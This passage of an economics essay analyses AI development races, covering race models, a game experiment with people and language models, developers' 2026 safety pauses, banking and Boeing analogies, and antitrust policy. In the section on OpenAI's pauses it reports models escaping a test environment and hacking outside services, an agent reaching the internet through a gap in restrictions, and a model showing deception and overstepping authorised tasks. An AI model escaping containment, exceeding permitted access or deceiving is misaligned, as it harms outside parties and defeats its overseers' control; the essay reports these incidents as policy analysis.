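Doubling the prize has the same effect on developers' choices as halving both the price of computing and the cost of a disaster. With θ at 2, each developer uses 84 per cent more computing for safety and doubles its computing for performance, and the risk rises to 13.9 per cent. With θ at 0.5, the risk hardly changes, but it would fall if a disaster cost developers only the prize, because a larger prize would give them more to protect. In Gan's model, a larger share for the winner makes developers race harder.

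Governments can increase the reward for winning the race without paying developers directly, for example by reserving public contracts or a protected home market for the leading model. Subsidies to a model's users can have the same effect. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines a subsidy for each unit of use and notes that the developer can respond by raising its licence fee. If the developer captures most of the subsidy through the higher fee, a programme meant to spread AI through the economy also increases the reward for winning.

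## Do people and companies behave as the race models predict?

Most race models predict that competitors take less care when a rival is close and winning is worth a lot. They assume that players calculate their interests exactly, which real people and companies may not do. Researchers have run a simple AI race with paid volunteers, and developers' decisions in 2026 provide a rougher test with far more at stake.

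### Volunteers in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

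Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the other player did. But a winner who had chosen it risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Losers faced no such risk. The next table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

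| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe choice against a player who always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe choice against a careful opponent was very profitable even at the highest risk level. But at the two higher risk levels, pairs who always chose Unsafe did much worse than pairs who always chose Safe.

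After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group later.

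The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for players' first choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it did not. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate changed sign, so those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

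The rules may also explain part of the effect. A player too far behind to win could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 points, so players in that position may have chosen it for the points rather than out of panic about the race.

The evidence that players copied each other is stronger. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Earlier rounds influenced both players' choices, so this doesn't prove that one choice caused the next. But it is consistent with people being more careful when they can see a rival being careful.

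### Language models in the same race

A second team had AI models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

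Players differed in ways these averages don't show. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while nearly all the games played by the two Claude models fell into two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people's choices hardly changed with the risk. An evolutionary model of the game, in which players imitate whoever earns more, predicts 99 per cent Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98 per cent at 60 and 2 per cent at 90. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit that model to their players only by assuming that earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread.

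Telling an AI model to play as an executive who liked risk, rather than one who avoided it, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer that lets AI systems make research decisions may therefore be setting how cautious those systems are when it writes their instructions.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five AI players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of rounds respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs changed too, so these results cannot isolate the effect of competition on caution.

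It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model the team tested, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The team didn't report this test for the seven models it compared with people.

### What a £2 prize can show

The experiment with people always had two players and the same prize, so it didn't test the race models' two main predictions, that more rivals or a bigger prize lead to less care. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. In a real race, most of the danger may fall on outsiders, and people might be more or less careful when they could harm strangers.

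Unlike these players, companies also have lawyers, regulators and employees who can resign in protest, and they can talk to one another. They see much less of their rivals' safety work than the players saw of each other's choices. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match a competitor's risks even when both would earn more by holding back, but we can learn little from it about how a board would weigh billions of dollars against a small chance of catastrophe.

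### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 three developers gave up some speed or capability and cited safety as the reason.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What it did meanwhile or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Continued smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repaired and tested its network restrictions |
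| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Moonshot, October | Cyberattack material in the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | No end date | Published the model's weights |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Continued smaller-scale research |

The August pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have dangerous hacking abilities. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber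 capabilities* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. It also reveals that OpenAI had not previously monitored all the training runs in which models used tools. The company extended its monitoring only after the July incident. The race models would predict this, because a precaution that had seemed too burdensome became worthwhile once its absence had hurt the company itself.

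OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September after an agent in training reached the public internet through a gap in the company's restrictions. OpenAI said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). The company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026)), but they didn't estimate how large the disadvantage was.

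These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a developer never stops. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic already had more revenue. But the pauses are compatible with a more careful version. In Gan's high-risk scenario with three racing developers, a month's delay is worthwhile to one of them if it removes 8.3 per cent of the hazard. At the same rate, an 11-day pause would have to remove about 3 per cent of the hazard, and fixing a known flaw in the containment of a developer's most capable models might well do that. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing.

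The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly ambiguous. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Businesses don't want to buy a model with those faults, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve it as well as a safety one. The company lost the sales the model would have made before GPT-6.2 replaced it about a month later.

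Competitors did not publicly match either pause at the time. Anthropic and Google both brought out new leading models that autumn.

### Anthropic's delay and Moonshot's omission

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by self-interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off pre-training its next model until January to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

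By the same calculation, a six-week delay to all of a developer's progress would have to remove about 11 per cent of the hazard to be worthwhile. The benefit looks much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Anthropic may care more about other people's safety than the models assume, or the delay may set it back only slightly because its smaller-scale research continues. It was also first on the Progress Index and had just raised $81 billion, and some race models predict that a developer with a comfortable lead will take more care.

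In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman responded to the idea of slowing down by arguing for shared standards that would limit every developer. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay. Altman and Brockman reasoned that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This is the race models' argument, made by a developer. It is also convenient for a company that has just paused and would gain if its rivals had to do the same.

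Moonshot gave up capability rather than time to limit misuse. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent. Leaving out a dangerous ability matters more for a company that publishes its weights, because it can't withdraw the ability later. The commercial cost was probably small, since most customers want a model for ordinary programming. There is no record of a competitor copying the measure.

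### How much do developers spend on safety?

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. A company with a fixed amount of computing could therefore do about 17 per cent less of the monitored work. If all research computing carried the same overhead, software progress would slow by about 8 per cent under Greenblatt's formula. That slowdown is noticeable but much smaller than the one stopping would cause.

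The figure doesn't show what share of OpenAI's budget goes to safety, because it leaves out salaries, alignment research and the monitoring of work that doesn't use inference, and OpenAI has not said how much of its computing it monitors. Pledges are not a reliable guide to spending either. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, but Fortune reported the following year that the team never received anything close to that.

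Testing time is easier to observe from outside. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days to examine new models, and that one person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The shorter testing time is consistent with growing competitive pressure, but automated tests had also become faster, and a developer that releases small updates often may need less time for each one.

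These figures can't be used to compare developers. It is also hard to say what counts as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it sell better. Testing whether safety spending falls as competition increases would require the same measure from several developers over several years, and they don't publish one.

### Competition and caution in banking

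Economists have much better data on banks, which also profit from risks that partly fall on others. If a bank with insured deposits fails, the insurer bears much of the loss.

One theory holds that competition makes banks reckless because it leaves them less to lose. Suppose a gamble would earn a bank an extra $12 million with a probability of 90 per cent and ruin it otherwise. A bank whose future profits are worth $150 million to its owners should refuse, because the gamble would reduce their expected wealth to about $146 million. If competition cuts the value of those profits to $80 million, the gamble raises expected wealth to about $83 million, and the bank accepts. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) provides evidence for this theory. Large American banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing,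 which suggests that lenders thought them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that market power can also make borrowers take more risk. Suppose a business borrows $100 for either a safe project, which has a 95 per cent chance of returning $120, or a risky one, which has a 60 per cent chance of returning $128. If the project fails, the business repays nothing. At 5 per cent interest, it expects to make $14.25 from the safe project and $13.80 from the risky one. At 8 per cent, it expects $11.40 and $12.00, so it switches to the risky project. A bank that uses its market power to charge more can therefore end up with riskier loans.

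Both effects can operate at once. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo showed in 2010 that higher interest rates also give a bank more income from the loans that don't fail. In their model, more competition makes banks safer when there are few of them and can make them riskier when there are already many. Studies of actual banks have found support for each side, so banking offers no general rule that fewer competitors mean more caution.

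Keeley's argument applies to AI better than Boyd and De Nicoló's does. Keeley's banks earned their profits from positions they already held, much like the guaranteed value that made developers more careful in Gan's model. But much of a frontier developer's value still depends on winning the contest. A higher price for AI might lead a customer to save money on checking the model's work, but that customer is not like a borrower who can walk away from a debt. Supervisors can also measure a bank's capital and order it to hold more, whereas there is no agreed measure of an AI developer's safety reserves.

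### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airbus and Boeing form a duopoly in large passenger aircraft, and governments have subsidised both. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new design, but within weeks of that deal it decided to put new engines on its 1960s-era 737.

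The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

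Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. On 200 aircraft, that would come to $200 million. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and extra production costs. At those figures, avoiding the training made financial sense only if Boeing thought it raised the chance of such a crisis by less than about 1 percentage point. Large potential losses did not make the company careful, because its managers underestimated the danger. In 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge for $2.5 billion, of which only $244 million was a criminal penalty.

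Regulation failed too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing pilots misled the agency about MCAS. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft first, European regulators followed, and the FAA did so a day after them. A country whose national champion is in trouble may therefore need foreign regulators to act first.

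Rivalry can't fully explain Boeing's shortcut. Airbus was in the same race, but its newer design had more room for large engines and did not need similar software. Having only two producers also protected Boeing after the crashes, because Airbus was already sold out for years and airlines could not easily switch. A third manufacturer might have increased both the pressure to hurry before the crashes and the punishment after them. The case is weaker evidence about subsidies, since both companies received them and only Boeing took this shortcut.

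AI developers face less control before a release than Boeing did. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell a new aircraft, while no frontier developer needs one to release a model in the United States. Regulators can ground a fleet within days, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Investigators can recover a flight recorder after a crash, and Boeing could study two crashes and repair the aircraft. An AI developer may get no chance to fix its mistake if its first serious failure is a system that people cannot shut down.

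## Which policies could slow the race while keeping economies of scale?

The best-known joint safety commitment by frontier developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not limit how fast they develop AI. President Donald Trump, who now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", signed it with executives of six companies on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia.

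Each company should set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

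The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though the signatories accept that turning the measures into law may make sense later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". No Chinese developer signed, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find.

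A board safety committee may matter more than it seems, because receiving regular reports makes it harder for directors to ignore a danger. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million in 2021. But such lawsuits compensate shareholders for the company's losses, so they do little to make directors consider harm to anyone else.

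### Comparing policies in one model

Gan's model of three racing developers allows a rough comparison of policies. A developer in the model delays another month only if this reduces the danger enough to make up for waiting and for losing ground to its rivals. The table uses his high-risk scenario.

| Policy | What it changes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75% |
| A fourth developer enters | Number of rivals | 81% |
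| One developer slows to the pace of a common rule | One developer's speed | 57% |
| Every developer spends 25% of its computing on safety, up from 5% | Safety research | 54% |
| Two developers instead of three | Number of rivals | 53% |
| Winner's prize cut by two-thirds | Reward for winning | 49% |
| Early arrival counts half as much | Value of a lead | 49% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | Everyone's speed | 47% |
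| Common rule with no limit on delay | Everyone's speed | 6% |
| Every developer publishes all its findings at once | Value of a lead, and who bears the danger | 6% |

The order of the rows is more informative than the percentages, which depend on a starting figure that nobody has measured. If the danger were lower, the policies would differ less.

When one developer slows to the common-rule pace, its two rivals cut the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Rivals don't always slow down. They have a better chance of the prize when a competitor holds back, which gives them more to protect, but an extra month's lead may also gain them more. Gan shows that, starting from equal speeds, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing only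 if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three it must be more than three times B, and with four more than eight times, so unilateral restraint is less likely to spread in a crowded race.

A joint pledge would need someone to enforce it, because each developer would gain by breaking it. At the common-rule pace, a month of delay removes only 0.25 per cent of hazard, but a racing developer would accept the delay only if it removed about 8.3 per cent.

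The Accord's audits could lead developers to do more safety research, but in the model they then race harder. When a quarter of their computing goes to safety, they raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25 per cent improvement would lower the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if their speed stayed the same, but with the faster pace it falls only to 66 per cent.

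The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because Gan leaves revenue from customers out of their aims. In the model, a developer can use 25 per cent of its computing for safety and 75 per cent for capability research, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would have to keep some computing for customers. Audits may therefore reduce the risk more than the table suggests, though developers would still be rewarded for being first.

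The row with a 12-month limit is the most useful for a government, because a rule that stretched an 18-month period to almost six years would be very hard to keep in force. A one-year delay lowers the risk more than reducing the number of developers from three to two. It also lets each company keep its computing and customers, and therefore its economies of scale.

### Publishing every finding

The policy in the last row of the table appears to solve the whole problem without a speed limit. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so it would bear the full addition to the shared danger instead of a third of it. With both reasons for racing gone, developers would choose the same pace that a common rule would set. They would also stop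 paying to make the same discoveries separately.

The result holds only if developers publish their research in full and immediately. A three-month delay would give the discoverer a head start of the same length, and keeping research private would restore the incentive to hurry. Open-weight models fall well short of this standard because their developers publish a finished model some time after making the discoveries behind it.

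Foreign rivals could also read the published findings. If American developers published everything and Chinese developers didn't, the Americans would slow down while giving their competitors free research. Gan doesn't address this. He also treats misaligned AI as the danger and doesn't consider people who use AI to do harm. A method that makes models better at finding software flaws helps attackers as soon as it is public, and nobody can withdraw it.

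Paying for the research would be difficult as well. In the model, the winner's prize stays the same size and a lottery decides who gets it. In a real market, developers with identical AI models would have to compete on price, which could eliminate the profit they need to cover their fixed costs. Publishing only safety findings avoids most of these drawbacks, but developers would still be rewarded for a lead in capability.

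### Can rivals slow down without a government?

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on when self-interested companies could manage such a pause without a government.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading model gets ahead of it. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two firms that are level do better by advancing together at the safe pace than by racing when the effective hazard, roughly the average danger of racing, exceeds

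(1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose that α is 60 per cent a year, β is 40 per cent and g is one half. Both firms' profits then grow by 20 per cent a year if they race and by 10 per cent a year at the safe pace. The safe pace is better for both if racing carries an annual risk of disaster above about 10 per cent. Because firms count only their own profits, they could accept a risk of 9 per cent a year.

The threat of a response sustains the safe pace. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so the first gains only a short lead in return for more danger. This threat works when the hazard is high, and the firms then have no reason to race indefinitely. When the hazard is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, and the firms' expectations of each other can determine which happens. When the hazard is low, only racing is stable, and even a low danger adds up over a long race.

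Hidden progress makes pacing harder. A firm whose internal models become visible only at release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Developers already use internal models that are stronger than their public ones, so a promise to slow releases would restrain them much less than a promise to slow research.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop development only once, and permanently. The danger comes from development itself, so it ends when both firms stop. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still, but carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster. Both firms may then continue. If they can observe each other perfectly, neither continues once the gain falls below the risk, because each can safely stop knowing that the other will see this and stop too.

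Delays in detecting a stop can undo this. If a firm learns very slowly that its rival has stopped, stopping only gives the other firm a long lead, and in some equilibria both race until disaster strikes. With shorter delays, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second. Under certain conditions, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay, so an inspector who reports in two weeks instead of eight would cut this limit by about three-quarters.

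Distrust between firms can do more harm than delay in detecting that a rival has stopped. If each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, whatever the danger, both race until disaster even though both are rational. Greater trust makes an early stop possible, and with enough of it two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can initially do harm because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

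Both papers focus on two equally capable firms, while frontier AI has more than two, some in countries that distrust each other. But the papers identify a practical role for the Accord's auditors, who could tell each company and the public whether the other companies had slowed down. At present, the auditors have no limit on development speed to check and no duty to publish anything.

### Mergers, price regulation and liability

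A government that wants fewer racers could allow mergers, which would also save fixed costs. But a merged company would keep both developers' computing power and could advance faster, so a merger would probably reduce the risk by less than the table's row for two developers suggests.

If costs do favour one or two companies, the traditional answer is to regulate them like utilities. Narechania and another legal scholar, Ganesh Sitaraman, want governments to consider regulating AI companies' prices and products, funding competitors or a public alternative, and requiring more democratic governance. Goldstein and Salib reply that utility-style price and quality rules would be "especially pernicious", because the hope of temporary market power gives companies a reason to innovate.

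In the race models, a smaller prize for the winner lowers the risk because developers have less reason to hurry. Goldstein and Salib see this weaker incentive as the cost of price regulation, but from the standpoint of safety it is the main benefit. Which view is right depends on how dangerous the next models are, which economics can't determine.

The form of regulation also affects how much developers invest. Regulators let many utilities charge enough to earn a set return on their investment. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this rewards a company for investing too much. If a developer can borrow at 8 per cent and the regulator allows it to earn 10 per cent on its data centres, it gains $20 million a year from every extra billion dollars of computing, whether or not the computing is needed. Regulation of this kind could encourage larger training runs. A cap on prices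 or total profit wouldn't have this effect, but a regulator would struggle to set a fair price for a product that changes every few months.

Liability makes developers pay for harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted those losses. But liability adds little in the worst cases, because a catastrophe that destroys a company leaves nobody to sue. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose one in every thousand escapes from a test environment would cause $100 billion of damage. A charge of $100 million per escape would make the developer pay the full expected cost while it still has the money. The difficulty is that a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand probability without ever having seen the catastrophe.

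### Keeping the market open, or waiting

Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to act before the market closes to new competitors. In a 2023 paper, they proposed that authorities stop leading developers from using their position to shut out rivals or take over the industries that depend on their models, and that regulators set quality standards, including safety standards, for the most capable models. In later work, they pay particular attention to vertical integration, where one company controls, for example, both the cloud and the model.

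Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now". They think fast followers leave developers with little market power to abuse, and that some market power encourages invention, as a patent does. The Trump administration took a similar position in March 2026. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, said the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" and that concentration did not seem to be a problem (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)).

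Waiting to act is harmful if a company that has become dominant can resist regulation, as supporters of early action fear. For safety, however, the choice of remedy matters more than the timing. Paying a new company to reach the frontier raises the risk in Gan's scenario because it adds a competitor to the race. A rule that lets business customers take their data and settings to another supplier lowers that risk by making an early lead less valuable.

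A ban on exclusive deals between cloud companies and developers could slow the race by making a lead harder to protect, or speed it up by helping newcomers get computing. The safest way to use competition policy would be to make it easy for customers to switch providers and to support companies that adapt existing models, since those companies don't need to race. Customers would get more choice, and the few companies at the frontier could still spread their fixed costs over a large market.

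### Paying for safety

Governments can also influence developers by attaching conditions to subsidies. In the earlier example, a developer refused a worthwhile delay because it would have lost $40 million. A subsidy of slightly more than that, conditional on the delay, would change its decision.

The price is much higher when the developer is racing for a large prize. In Gan's scenario, if one of three developers delays alone by a month, it loses 2.75 per cent of its expected value, before counting the danger it avoids. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was in November, that is about $41 billion, compared with the EU's entire public contribution of $11.4 billion to its AI gigafactories. If all three delayed together, none would fall behind the others, and each would lose 0.25 per cent, or $3.75 billion for a company of that size. Conditional subsidies therefore make most sense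 when every frontier developer accepts the same condition, but a law could then impose that condition without paying them.

A government can also attach conditions to things that developers find hard to get elsewhere, such as sites for data centres. These conditions are strongest before construction starts, because switching off a running data centre also hurts the government that wanted it.

Sharing safety research is the most direct way to keep economies of scale. If three developers each spend $1 billion on the same problem, they could instead solve it together for $1 billion and spend the other $2 billion on different problems. A public institute could do the research and give the results to everyone, including small developers that could not afford it themselves. Developers will still be reluctant to share methods that also make models more capable, and they may speed up development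 as models become safer. In Gan's calculations, faster development cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit of more productive safety research, leaving most of it.

### What antitrust law allows

When developers discuss safety, they are competitors making an agreement, so competition law applies. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety alone is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to stop cheap work from endangering the public.

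| What developers do together | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Set safety standards | Rule of reason | Usually allowed if the process is open and nobody has to comply |
| Do joint safety research | Rule of reason, with no triple damages if they notify the government | Automatically exempt up to a combined market share of 25%, under certain conditions |
| Agree to slow development | High risk without new law or guidance | Treaty bans limits on "technical development" unless strict conditions are met |

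The Accord mainly covers the first row, but agreeing on standards at regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature doesn't provide immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme on the grounds that officials had informally approved it.

The third row has already led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They don't object to any company slowing down by itself, but they argue that an agreement to do so gives paying customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies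 on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Competitors that merely watch and imitate one another don't break American law. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's models could therefore be legal if each firm decided for itself. But pacing works best when firms know one another's private progress, and a court may treat exchanging that information as evidence of an agreement. An independent body that collected and published the information would reduce this legal risk.

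AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators nevertheless tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

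It is reasonable to be suspicious when AI companies ask to coordinate on a slowdown, because they could profit by using their meetings to discuss prices or keep out newcomers. But that doesn't mean the danger is invented. An antitrust exemption could cover limits on training and exclude any agreement on prices, customers or output.

Many lawyers think a smaller step than an antitrust exemption would be enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) gathers the views of competition experts, most of whom oppose an exemption but would welcome guidance. Companies can already request a business review letter from the Justice Department, or an advisory opinion from the FTC, to learn whether officials would challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate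 suggests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) considers new legislation as well as guidance. A letter from the Justice Department wouldn't stop customers from suing, so it gives less protection to a slowdown than a law would.

European competition law permits some agreements between competitors about technology and prohibits others. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient washing machines, because the energy saved and pollution avoided outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pact between AI companies to delay dangerous models would have a similar purpose to the washing machine agreement, but it would limit technical progress, as the car makers' agreement did.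 The companies would have to show that customers shared the benefits and that a milder agreement wouldn't work. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors don't cover agreements to slow AI.

Competition law is thus most lenient toward voluntary standards, but the race models imply that only a binding limit would change much. Legislation avoids this conflict, because a company that obeys a law isn't making an agreement with its competitors. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation in advance to any exemption.

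### Limits between countries

A national speed limit would not bind foreign developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the public frontier in early December. If American developers made no progress for a year and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese developers could catch up by about March. They might take longer without new American models to learn from, but a government would be unwise to rely on that.

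Limits on subsidies would save taxpayers money but probably do little to slow frontier development, where private investment is far larger than subsidies. They matter more for countries considering a new national champion, since an agreement not to fund one could keep an extra developer out of the race. Trade law is a poor basis for such an agreement because its subsidy rules don't cover models sold as a service.

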